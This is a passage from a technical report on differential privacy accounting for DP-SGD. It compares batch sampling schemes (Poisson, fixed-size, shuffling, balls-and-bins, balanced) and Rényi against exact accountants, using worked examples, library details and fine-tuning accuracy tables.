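The worst case arises when every other message has a clipped gradient of full length pointing the opposite way. In units of the clipping norm, and along that one direction, call the other gradients −1 and the target's gradient 1. A batch without the target sums to −500. A batch with it contains 499 others and sums to −498. The target has moved the sum by 2, where under Poisson sampling it would have moved it by 1. The observer therefore compares

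- without the message, N(0, σ²);
- with the message in the dataset, (1−q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(2, σ²).

Dividing everything by 2 gives the Poisson problem with noise multiplier σ/2. Lebeda and colleagues prove that the pair is the worst case when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, so fixed-size batches need exactly twice the noise for the same guarantee.

The effect of fixed-size batches on ε depends on where the run falls relative to the jump in the Rényi curve. Fixed-size batches replace σ by σ/2, so the approximate Rényi divergence of a step becomes αq²·(e^(4/σ²) − 1)/2. At σ = 4 this is 4.4 times the value under Poisson sampling, and ε about doubles because it grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. At σ = 1 it is 31 times the Poisson value, and the jump also moves down to low orders. For the company's run at σ = 1, ε under the original conversion rises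 from 2.54 to about 17.

Lebeda and colleagues give an example just as plausible for real training, with 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.001 and σ = 0.8. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.96 under Poisson sampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. Raising δ to 10⁻⁴ lowers the fixed-size ε only to 10.62, while Poisson sampling gives 1.19 even at δ = 10⁻⁷. The last term of the Rényi sum explains most of the gap. It reaches 1 at an order of about 9.8 for σ = 0.8 but at about 3.2 for σ = 0.4, which leaves the accountant almost no usable orders.

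Several groups have worked on Rényi bounds for fixed-size batches, including Wang and colleagues, whose analysis found the phase transition. *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches* (Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for batches drawn with and without replacement. Its bound for sampling without replacement is about four times smaller than the best earlier computable bound. The paper covers both the add-or-remove and replace-one rules.

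Replace-one is the harder case for exact accountants. For a single step, Lebeda and colleagues identify the worst pair of datasets, in which one has every record at −1 and the other has a single record changed to 1. Over many steps, neither direction of that pair is guaranteed to dominate the other, and an adversary may be able to mix them. They also correct an earlier claim by Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2020) that Poisson sampling and fixed-size batches give identical guarantees under replace-one. The exact-style accountant they built for this setting does not generally beat the Rényi accountant, which is consistent with Bok's finding that Rényi accounting sometimes gives the smaller ε for fixed-size batches.

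### Shuffling: a lower bound for one epoch

Shuffling has the same weakness because it also fixes the batch size. In addition, each record appears only once per epoch, which makes the steps dependent. Nobody has a tight formula for the ε of shuffled DP-SGD. Proving that a claimed ε is too small is much easier, because it takes only one pair of neighbouring datasets and one set of outcomes that violates the inequality.

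In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) used the same opposing gradients. Every record contributes −1 except the target, which contributes 1 in one dataset and is blank, contributing 0, in the other. Blanking the target keeps the number of records fixed, which shuffling into equal batches requires. With b records per batch, every batch sums to −b except the target's, which sums to −b + 2 if the target is 1 and −b + 1 if it is blank. After adding b to each output, the observer sees noise centred on 0 in every batch except the target's, where it is centred on 2 or 1.

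The observer does not know which batch is the special one, and that ignorance is supposed to be the benefit of shuffling. Chua and colleagues' test ignores the question and looks at the largest output of the whole epoch. Take their example of 10,000 steps, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and ask whether the largest output exceeds 4.25:

- If the target is 1, its batch exceeds 4.25 with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.
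- If the target is blank, its batch does so with probability 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹.
- The other 9,999 batches together do so with probability of about 10⁻¹³.

The inequality then becomes 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≤ e^ε × 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ + 10⁻⁶, so e^ε must be at least about 59,600, and Chua and colleagues accordingly report ε > 10.994. Reading the data in a fixed order without shuffling gives ε ≈ 10.997, so shuffling lowers ε by at most 0.003. For Poisson sampling with the same settings, ε is below 1.96 by an exact accountant and below 3.43 by a Rényi accountant.

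The gap arises because a small δ makes the guarantee depend on very rare outcomes. To hide the target, one of the other 9,999 batches would have to produce an equally extreme output by chance, and at this threshold none of them does. More noise narrows the absolute gap but doesn't close it. At σ = 1.3, the Poisson ε is below 0.031 and the shuffled ε is above 0.26. Less noise widens the gap. At σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, Poisson sampling achieves a δ below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, while shuffling needs a δ of at least 0.226.

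Under Poisson sampling, the other records in a batch reveal nothing about whether the target is there, because each is included independently of it. With shuffling, the batch containing the target has 499 of the company's other messages, one fewer than the other batches. If those messages could have gradients longer than the clipping norm, that batch would stand out completely and the observer would know exactly where the target was. Clipping prevents that, but a gap of one full-length gradient is already enough to cause most of the leakage.

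The comparison reverses at very large ε. Chua and colleagues prove that for any noise level there is an ε beyond which Poisson sampling needs a larger δ than a fixed order does. Poisson sampling can by chance put a record in several batches, which cannot happen with a fixed or shuffled order.

### Several epochs

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), by the same researchers, extends the bound to longer training runs. It covers, among other cases, programs that shuffle once and reuse the order in every epoch. The target example is then in the same position every time, so the observer can average the outputs from each position over all E epochs. This reduces the problem to the one-epoch problem with noise multiplier σ/√E.

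The company's 1,000 steps are ten epochs of 100 batches, which reduces the effective σ from 1 to 1/√10, or about 0.32. For shuffled batches, the largest-output test then gives a lower bound on ε of about 17.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A fixed order gives the same value to one decimal place, and shuffling is never worse than a fixed order, so ε for shuffling is essentially 17.9, compared with 2.11 from the Poisson calculation.

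Programs that reshuffle in every epoch are harder to analyse because no single threshold works for all ten epochs. Chua and colleagues sort each epoch's largest output into narrow intervals, which gives two discrete distributions, and compose these numerically. Discarding the rest of the output can only make the two datasets harder to tell apart, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In their comparisons, reshuffling needs much more noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. The company could safely report 17.9 for a reshuffled run too, but the true value may be lower by an amount not yet known. The published upper bounds for shuffling were often no better than the fixed-order value.

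All of these bounds describe the worst case. Real gradients do not line up against one message, and finding out how much of the gap an attacker can use requires auditing shuffled training runs. But differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, so reporting a Poisson ε for a shuffled run is false whether or not anyone can exploit the gap.

Poisson sampling does not rescue a run with very little noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that one shuffled epoch of M steps must either have

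σ ≥ 1/√(2·ln M)

or let a worst-case observer do much better than guessing. For 10,000 steps the threshold is 0.23. Below it, the observer has a test that errs no more than about 27% of the time in either direction, and no honest ε can be much below 1. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, and the same limit applies to Poisson sampling up to a constant factor. It is a floor for hopeless cases and says nothing against the company's σ = 1.

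### Why projects shuffle and report the Poisson epsilon

DP-SGD implementations have drawn batches differently from how the privacy analysis assumes since the method was introduced. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they permuted the data and split it into batches for efficiency, but assumed Poisson sampling to make the analysis easier. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice of shuffling the data while assuming Poisson sampling common but inaccurate. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most practical implementations still follow it.

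The reasons for avoiding Poisson sampling are mostly computational. The size of a Poisson-sampled batch varies from step to step, but the software that compiles training code for accelerators is designed for fixed sizes. In JAX, changing the input shape triggers a new compilation, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes. When a program splits each batch over many chips, the batch size also has to be a multiple of the number of chips. Drawing records at random from a dataset too large for memory requires random disk access, which is far slower than reading sequentially. Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch, offers Poisson sampling, but its version works well only when the program can fetch any record quickly.

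The publicly available privacy accountants assume Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy's accounting function prints a reminder of this assumption, but users can ignore it. Many researchers thought the difference between Poisson sampling and other ways of drawing batches was negligible until the 2024 papers quantified it.

Real programs may not shuffle the data properly. Standard data loaders often keep a buffer of records, return a random one and replace it with the next record in the file. If the buffer is smaller than the dataset, a record near the start of the file is less likely to come out near the end of the epoch than one that started there. The bounds for shuffling do not cover this case.

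### Truncated Poisson sampling and batches drawn in advance

*Scalable DP-SGD* also offers a way to run Poisson sampling on large data while giving every batch the same shape. The program sets a maximum batch size. If a Poisson draw is smaller, the program fills the empty places with dummy records of weight zero, which don't change the sum of gradients. If the draw is larger, the program keeps a random subset.

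Padding costs no privacy. Truncation does, because a record in a full batch pushes another one out, just as in fixed-size sampling. Chua and colleagues handle this by adding to δ the quantity

T·(1 + e^ε)·Ψ,

where T is the number of steps and Ψ is the probability that a Poisson draw exceeds the maximum. They suggest raising the maximum until the addition is no more than 10⁻⁵ of the target δ.

For the company, with 1,000 steps, ε = 2.11 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Ψ must be about 10⁻¹⁴. The batch size averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, so the maximum has to be about 680. More than a quarter of a typical batch is then dummies, which the computer still has to process. A maximum of 580 would waste much less computation, and a draw would exceed it only about once in 5,000 steps, but the formula would then add more than 1 to δ, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

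Ganesh's *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) removes much of that waste. The proof separates steps where the other records leave room in the batch from steps where they already fill it. When there is room, the target moves the sum by at most 1, and the ordinary Poisson analysis applies. When the batch is full, the target can enter only by displacing another record, so the shift is 2, but the target is also less likely to survive truncation. Since the number of other records does not depend on the target, the accountant can treat each step as a random choice between the two cases, with the outcome made public, and mix their privacy loss distributions. The company would then have to account for the doubled shift only in the rare steps that overflow.

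The formula gives the plain Poisson guarantee if truncation never happens and the fixed-size guarantee if it always does. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the formula holds only for a stated dataset size n, so Ganesh advises against using it when a company also publishes other statistics from the same data. Zero-out and replace-one adjacency avoid this problem because neighbouring datasets have the same size. Google's accounting library includes the new analysis.

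Chua and colleagues avoid random access by drawing all the batches before training starts. They use MapReduce, a standard pattern for processing data on many machines. One pass over the data gives each record a random list of training steps. The system then groups the records by step, truncates or pads each group, and writes the batches to disk in order, so training can read them sequentially.

They tested the method on about 46 million records of online advertisements, where the model predicts whether someone will click. They varied the expected batch size from 1,024 to 262,144 at ε = 5 and δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. With the same σ, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling gave models of similar quality. When each method used the noise that its own analysis requires, Poisson sampling did better, even though the shuffled runs had an unfair advantage because they used only a lower bound on the noise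 they needed. In other runs, with ε from 1 to 256, shuffling did slightly better at the highest values of ε, where Poisson sampling needs more noise.

Without noise or clipping, Poisson sampling did worse than shuffling. One likely cause is that it skips some records. About 37% of records never enter a batch in one epoch's worth of steps, and about 0.7% still have not after five epochs. Over the company's ten epochs, about two messages out of 50,000 would never enter a batch.

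### Balls-and-bins sampling

Balls-and-bins sampling, also known as random allocation, uses each message once per epoch, as shuffling does, but does not fix the batch size. Each message is assigned independently and at random to one of the epoch's 100 batches. Batch sizes vary again, so the software still has to pad batches, but the other messages no longer reveal which batch contains the target. The observer must distinguish pure noise in all 100 outputs from noise with a shift of 1 in a single unknown output. In shuffling's worst case, the observer had to distinguish a shift of 2 from a shift of 1.

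van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, compare the two problems directly. For M batches, the Rényi divergence of one balls-and-bins epoch at order 2 is approximately (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M. With the company's settings that is 0.017 per epoch and 0.17 for ten epochs, the same as the Poisson total at order 2. For shuffling's worst case, the numerator approaches

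e^(4/σ²) + e^(1/σ²) − 2e^(2/σ²)

as the number of batches grows. At σ = 1 this is 42.5 against 1.7, so the divergence is about 25 times as large.

van Dijk and Ertan also show that, at a fixed σ and with very many batches, balls-and-bins over many epochs approaches the same limiting guarantee as Poisson sampling. For one epoch they give a formula that anyone can evaluate by hand, but it is loose. To guarantee that no test beats guessing by more than 0.01 at σ = 1, it asks for about 1.14 million batches, and the true advantage at that size is about twenty times smaller. It also requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M), which is 0.81 for a hundred batches and for σ = 1 is only a necessary condition.

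### Including each record in exactly k steps

Poisson sampling gives every record the same chance of entering the batch at every step, so the number of batches a record enters varies by chance. Over the company's 1,000 steps, a message enters 10 batches on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Dong and Özgür (2026) argue in *Less Random, More Private* that this variation weakens the privacy guarantee. They analyse balanced iteration subsampling, in which each record is independently assigned to exactly k of the T steps, chosen uniformly at random. For k = 1, this is the same as balls-and-bins.

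They compare it with every scheme in which records choose their steps independently of one another and appear k times on average. Suppose the target enters m batches, following a pattern x that the scheme produces with probability P(x). When the noise is very small, the observer can practically see the pattern, and the privacy loss approaches

m/(2σ²) + √m·Z/σ + ln P(x),

where Z is a standard normal variable. As σ shrinks, the first term outgrows the others. Its average is fixed at k/(2σ²), but under Poisson sampling some records have a far larger m than others, and δ depends on these unlucky cases. With k = 3 and T = 176, about one record in a thousand enters ten or more batches and about 5% enter none. At σ = 0.1 every extra appearance adds 50 to the privacy loss. Fixing m at k removes this variation.

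The noise term is then the same for every scheme that fixes m, so only ln P(x) can be improved. Its worst-case value is smallest when all patterns are equally likely. Picking any k steps therefore beats picking one step from each of k equal blocks, which allows fewer patterns. Balls-and-bins with a fresh draw in every epoch is such a block scheme.

With very large noise, a different term dominates the privacy loss. It depends on an example's average chance of appearing at each step and is smallest when that chance is the same at every step. Poisson sampling and balanced sampling both meet this condition, so they are almost equally good. Balanced sampling is slightly better in the next, much smaller term, again because the number of appearances does not vary.

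The optimality argument ranks the terms by size only as σ goes to zero or to infinity, and it gives no bound on δ at any σ in between. Ordinary noise levels can be far from either limit. At σ = 0.5 and the settings above, an extra appearance adds 2 to the first term on average, while under Poisson sampling it lowers ln P(x) by about 4, so the first term does not dominate. The argument also leaves out fixed-size batches and shuffling, where records do not enter batches independently.

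For noise levels in between, Dong and Özgür calculated the guarantee numerically. The likelihood ratio for balanced sampling is an average over every possible choice of k steps, about 2.6 × 10²³ choices for k = 10 and T = 1,000. A recursion that goes through the steps one at a time and tracks how many appearances remain computes the same average in about 10,000 operations. Dong and Özgür simulated many training outputs, computed the ratio for each and estimated δ from these ratios. The estimate can be wrong by chance, so the certified version of the method reserves part of δ for that error.

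They checked more than 60 combinations of settings taken from earlier training papers. The table gives the smallest σ that meets the target for each of five of them, with δ between 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

| Target ε | Steps T | Appearances k | Poisson, exact accountant | Balanced, Rényi bound | Balanced, certified simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 781 | 10 | 0.855 | 1.22 | 0.822 |
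| 1.26 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 205 | 1.42 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 250 | 82 | 19.4 | 25.5 | 19.5 |

The saving is largest in the first row, at 9.6%. It is about 3% in the third row, which has the company's sampling rate and number of steps. The saving shrinks as ε per appearance falls, and in the last row the certified value is slightly worse than with Poisson sampling because of the δ set aside for simulation error. Dong and Özgür trained no models and rely on earlier findings that balanced and Poisson sampling produce equally good models at equal noise. If so, less noise should mean a better model.

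By the bound in the Rényi column, balanced sampling needs 5% more noise than Poisson sampling in the first row and 71% more in the third, but the simulation shows that it needs less in both.

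## Numerical comparison: Rényi accountants against exact ones

The Rényi bound in Dong and Özgür's comparison overestimated the required noise because it discards information about the privacy loss. Exact accountants avoid this by using the whole privacy loss distribution (PLD). For Poisson-sampled DP-SGD, they give a smaller ε than a Rényi accountant does, slightly smaller at high noise and about half as large at low noise.

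### Computing δ from the whole distribution

Mironov and colleagues reduced a Poisson-sampled step to a single number z, the noisy sum along one direction. Its privacy loss is

L(z) = ln(1 − q + q·e^((2z−1)/(2σ²))).

In the company's second run, with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the loss never falls below −0.01 and exceeds 1 only if z is above 5.65. The distribution of z is known, so the accountant can compute the distribution of the loss L. For any ε, the exact δ is the expected value of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)). The term inside the expectation is small for a loss just above ε, because the factor e^ε in the definition of privacy already covers most of that outcome's probability, and it approaches 1 for very large losses.

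After T steps the accountant needs the distribution of the total loss. The composition theorem lets it treat the steps as independent copies of the worst-case step, and the distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, turned this into a practical procedure:

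1. Choose a range of losses, from −B to B, and record the density of one step's loss at n equally spaced points.
2. Apply the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which turns convolution into multiplication.
3. Raise each transformed value to the power T and transform back, which gives the distribution of the total loss.
4. Add up the part of that distribution above ε, with the weights 1 − e^(ε−s) for a loss s, to get δ.

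The procedure finds ε for a chosen δ by repeating the last step with Newton's method. It does the whole calculation in both directions, with and without the message, and keeps the larger δ.

The result is exact only in the limit of a wide range and a fine grid. For q = 0.01, σ = 1.5, 10,000 steps and ε = 1, the true δ is 0.04960. Koskela and colleagues got 0.04912 with 50,000 grid points, and 0.0422 when they cut the range off at ±2. Both errors make the run look more private than it is. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) therefore derives strict upper and lower bounds on δ, so a user can report the upper one.

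Later work made the calculation faster. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, describe the same distribution through a privacy loss random variable (PRV). The running time of their PRV accountant grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the earlier method's grew with that number to the power 1.5. *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (2022) repeatedly convolves the distribution with itself, so that seventeen doublings cover 131,072 steps, and coarsens the grid as the distribution widens.

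Floating-point rounding limits these methods when δ is very small. Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues (2022), in *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy*, found that Gopi and colleagues' accountant becomes inaccurate for such small δ.

### What the Rényi moments leave out

A Rényi accountant replaces the weight 1 − e^(ε−L) for privacy loss L with an exponential upper bound. Under the conversion of Balle and colleagues, the bound for order α equals the true weight at a single loss, ε + ln(α/(α−1)), and exceeds it everywhere else. At order 8, both are 0.125 at a loss of ε + 0.13, but at a loss of ε + 2 the true weight is 0.86 and the bound is about 59,000. Outcomes with very large losses can therefore dominate the Rényi calculation even when they are too rare to matter for δ.

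Rényi accounting overestimates ε only slightly if the total privacy loss is close to normally distributed. For one Gaussian step with σ = 1, no sampling and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact ε is 4.38, while the tighter Rényi conversion gives 4.73 and Mironov's original conversion gives 5.30.

Even the optimal conversion rule, conjectured in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) and proved by Riess and colleagues, cannot remove the gap entirely. For every point on the boundary of the region of error rates that a Rényi bound at one order allows, they give a mechanism with only two possible outputs that satisfies the bound and reaches that point. A tighter rule would be wrong for that mechanism, so any improvement needs information beyond the Rényi bounds. The optimal rule also uses orders between 0.5 and 1, which standard accountants skip, and leaving them out gives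 a worse result even for plain Gaussian noise.

The moments themselves contain more than this. If an accountant knows the worst-case pair of distributions, the exact moments at all orders determine the whole loss distribution. Alghamdi and colleagues exploit this with the saddle-point method, a standard statistical technique for estimating tail probabilities. Let K(t) be the logarithm of the average of e^(tL) for one step, the quantity that the moments accountant tracks. Their approximation is

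δ ≈ e^(T·K(t) − εt) / √(2π·[T·t²(1+t)²·K″(t) + t² + (1+t)²]),

where t solves T·K′(t) = ε + 1/t + 1/(t+1). The numerator is the Markov bound of the moments accountant, and the denominator corrects its overcount. For the company's first run, with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the numerator at ε = 0.96 is 0.0015 and the denominator is 185, so δ is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The cost of evaluating the formula does not grow with the number of steps.

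*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes a family of accountants that use the central limit theorem to approximate the total privacy loss with a normal distribution. They take less computation, but Alghamdi and colleagues found that the best-known version, Gaussian differential privacy, underestimates the privacy loss of sampled steps, which makes it unsafe. For the company's second run, it gives ε ≈ 1.6, while the saddle-point formula gives about 1.8.

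### How large the gap is

The table compares Rényi and exact accountants on four Poisson-sampled runs. The first two runs are the company's, and their exact values come from the saddle-point formula. The third is an example from Lebeda and colleagues, who published the exact value; its Rényi value comes from the sum over whole-number orders. Chua and colleagues published both values for the fourth run, as upper bounds.

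| σ | q | Steps | δ | Order the conversion needs | Order of the jump | Rényi ε | Exact ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 148 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 10 | 2.11 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 73 | 5.6 | 3.43 | 1.96 |

The fifth column gives the order that would minimize ε if the Rényi divergence kept growing in proportion to the order. The sixth gives the order at which the last term of the Rényi sum reaches 1 and the divergence starts to grow very quickly. At σ = 4, the accountant can use the order in the fifth column, and its ε is about 10% too large. At σ = 0.5, that order is about 73, but the accountant can only use orders below 6, and its ε is 75% too large. A low sampling rate also increases the overestimate, because it lowers the accumulated divergence much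 faster than it raises the order at which the divergence jumps.

Koskela and colleagues compared accountants at q = 0.01, with σ between 1 and 3, and found that the Rényi bound also overestimates ε when the number of steps is small. Little privacy loss has accumulated by then, so most of the reported ε comes from the conversion to (ε, δ)-DP.

These differences can distort comparisons of training methods. If a new paper uses an exact accountant and an older one used a Rényi accountant, the new method can run with less noise at the same stated ε and look better for that reason alone. Lebeda and colleagues recommend publishing σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and recomputing both values of ε with the same accountant when comparing two methods.

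### VaultGemma's noise under both accountants

Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps with σ = 0.6143 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. For this run, the PLD accountant in Google's library gives ε ≤ 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The team did not publish the sampling rate, but it can be inferred from their other figures. The training data contains 13 trillion tokens, which would fill about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Dividing the expected batch size by that number gives q ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. All results below that use this rate depend on this inference.

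At order 7, the total Rényi divergence over the 100,000 steps is 0.012. The conversion adds 3.34, for an ε of about 3.4. At order 8, the divergence jumps to 18. Allowing fractional orders lowers ε to about 3.2, at an order near 7.35. Almost all of this ε comes from the conversion, which would need an order of about 146 to work well at such a small δ. To certify ε = 2.0 with a Rényi accountant at the same q, the team would have had to raise σ from 0.61 to about 0.75, which is over 20% more noise per step.

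With so little noise, δ comes almost entirely from runs in which a single step produces an extreme output, so one step's loss distribution is enough to estimate it. This estimate reproduces Chua and colleagues' value of 1.96 in the last row of the table. For VaultGemma at the inferred rate it gives ε ≈ 1.7, below the published 2.0. The true sampling rate may have been closer to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or the team's accounting may have included slack. At the higher rate, the Rényi ε would be about 3.4 even with fractional orders, so the conclusion does not change. The Gaussian approximation would give an ε of roughly 0.3 for this run, because it leaves out the extreme outputs that cause the privacy loss.

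### When the list of orders sets a floor

Software evaluates the Rényi bound only at a fixed list of orders, which can raise the reported ε further if the list omits the best order. Opacus, the PyTorch privacy library, includes an example with q = 0.01, σ = 1, 300 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. The example checks only the orders 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100, and reports ε = 2.39 at order 5. Order 8 gives an ε of about 1.5 for the same run.

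For very small targets, the largest order on the list matters most. According to Meta's *Source code for opacus.accountants.rdp*, the library's Rényi accountant checks orders from 1.1 to 10.9 in steps of 0.1, and then whole numbers from 12 to 63. Suppose the training run reveals nothing at all, so that the divergence is zero at every order. At order 63 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion still adds

ln(62/63) − ln(63 × 10⁻⁵)/62 ≈ 0.10.

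With this list, no amount of noise can bring the reported ε below 0.10, and targets just above that require extra noise. If the company wanted ε = 0.15 for 1,000 steps at q = 0.01, it would need σ of about 8.2 with the default list, 7.5 with unlimited orders and 6.8 with an exact accountant. Opacus users can pass their own list of orders or switch to one of the library's exact accountants.

Google DeepMind's JAX-Privacy uses a longer list of Rényi orders: 50 from 1.01 to 8, every whole number from there to 63, and ten more up to 512 (*Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.accountants*, 2025). This lowers the floor on ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ to about 0.008. JAX-Privacy also offers a PLD accountant with a default grid spacing of 10⁻⁴. According to a comment in the code, spacings below 10⁻⁵ can make the computation slower and the result less accurate.

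Both of its accountants call Google's dp_accounting library. TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021) contains a shortcut for runs with almost no privacy loss. If the divergence R at some order is small enough that √(1 − e^(−R)) is below δ, the program returns ε = 0. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this requires R below about 10⁻¹⁰, so the shortcut does not apply to runs that merely have very strong privacy. The program also sums at most 1,000 terms of the series for each fractional order and drops any order whose series has not converged by then. Dropping an order can raise ε but never makes the guarantee false.

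### Fixed-size batches, where a Rényi accountant can win

An exact accountant is exact only for the pair of distributions it receives. With Poisson sampling and add-or-remove neighbours, Rényi and exact accountants use the same worst-case pair, so the exact accountant can give a looser bound only through numerical error. Bok showed in October 2026 that this does not hold for fixed-size batches when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record.

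The original record is x and its replacement is x′. Each batch contains the record with probability q. When it does, the sum of gradients shifts by a vector a if the record is x and by a vector b if it is x′. Clipping ensures that a, b and a − b each have length at most twice the clipping norm.

An exact accountant needs one pair of distributions that is at least as bad as every real pair at every ε, including negative values, because outcomes with negative loss affect the total over multiple steps. For positive ε, the worst case has a at full length and b at zero, and for negative ε it is the reverse. No real pair is worst for both, so the accountant joins the two halves into an artificial pair that is worse than any real one, and the excess accumulates over many steps.

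A Rényi accountant needs a pair that is worst only at the order in use, so it can use a real pair. Bok proved that in the worst pair, the points 0, a and b form a triangle whose sides from 0 to a and from a to b both have the full length of 2. Only the position of b can vary, from 0 itself to the third corner of an equilateral triangle. The accountant searches that range for the largest divergence, and the result improves on every earlier Rényi bound in Bok's comparisons.

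Bok also derived limits for small sampling rates and many steps, with T·q² held fixed. For the company's first run, where T·q² = 1 and σ = 4, the limits with fixed-size batches and δ = 10⁻⁵ give ε ≈ 2.57 for the exact accountants and at most 2.41 for the Rényi accountant. In Bok's numerical comparisons, though, the exact accountants often gave a lower ε for short runs, and the Rényi accountant gave a lower ε as the number of steps grew. Bok used the simple conversion of Balle and colleagues, so the optimal rule from Riess and colleagues could lower the Rényi values further.

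Lebeda and colleagues showed that computing δ for one pair of datasets does not necessarily give the exact guarantee under replacement. In their example, a record's gradient opposes all the others in the first step and agrees with them in the second, while its replacement does the reverse. With Laplace noise, this mixed case gives the largest δ for some values of ε, while using the worst single-step pair in either order for both steps gives the largest δ for others. With k steps there are k + 1 such combinations to check, and nobody has proved that the true worst case is among them. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that Gaussian noise avoids the problem. Until someone proves this, an accountant that composes one assumed worst pair under replacement may report an ε that is too small.

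In other settings, nobody can compute the exact distribution efficiently even though the worst pair is known. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026) study balls-and-bins batches combined with noise correlated across steps in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*. Simulation is possible, but the number of samples grows as 1/δ, so a δ of 10⁻⁸ needs 100,000 times as many samples as 10⁻³. They instead compute Rényi bounds with a recursion. For ordinary DP-SGD, the computation this requires grows with the number of batches times the square of the order, while an earlier method's grew exponentially with the order. For small ε, where the Rényi conversion is too loose, they switch to a different bound that treats the steps one at a time.

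## Fine-tuning experiments: how utility changes from very small to very large epsilon

This report has so far computed ε from a given σ, but teams that fine-tune a model usually do the reverse. They choose a target ε, fix δ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and look for the smallest σ that keeps the accountant's ε within the target. Since ε falls as σ rises, they can find this σ by binary search, and *How to DP-fy ML* names a routine in Google's accounting library that does so.

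The table does this for the company's run of 1,000 steps with q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using a Rényi accountant with whole-number orders and the tighter conversion. The last column gives the length of the noise vector on the average gradient, in units of the clipping norm C, assuming a model with a million trainable parameters and batches of 500.

| ε | σ | Noise length per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 22 |
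| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 9.1 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 15.5 | 0.50 | 1 |

At σ = 0.6, for example, the best order is 3, where 1,000 steps cost 4.30 and the conversion adds 4.80. The first row needs an order near 125, which a default list may not contain. The Gaussian approximation gives a similar answer with less work. It treats the whole run as one release of a normally distributed number that a single message can shift by μ standard deviations, where

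μ = q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

At σ = 10 this gives μ ≈ 0.032 and an ε just under 0.1. That is an estimate and not a guarantee.

Raising ε from 2.1 to 9.1 reduces the noise by only 40%, while lowering it from 2.1 to 0.1 increases the noise more than tenfold. Halving σ roughly doubles ε when noise is high, but raises it much more when noise is low, because the jump in the Rényi curve limits the usable orders.

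If noise is what damages a fine-tuned model, its utility should hardly change between ε = 3 and ε = 8 but drop quickly as ε falls below 1.

### From epsilon 3 to epsilon 8

The experiments in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* test the first half of that prediction. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples plus invented test secrets. The examples covered three tasks: sorting news articles into four topics (the AG News dataset), judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), and listing the personal details in a passage. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. The privacy unit was one training example and δ was 10⁻⁵. The table gives average percent accuracy over three runs for Gemma-2-2B,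 which Google trained without differential privacy, and VaultGemma-1B, which it pretrained with differential privacy. On the personal-details task, an answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

| Model and task | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, news topics | 87.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, inference | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, personal details | 84.8 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 97.7 |
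| VaultGemma-1B, news topics | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 90.7 |
| VaultGemma-1B, inference | 36.3 | 36.7 | 37.7 | 59.9 |
| VaultGemma-1B, personal details | 59.5 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 92.2 |

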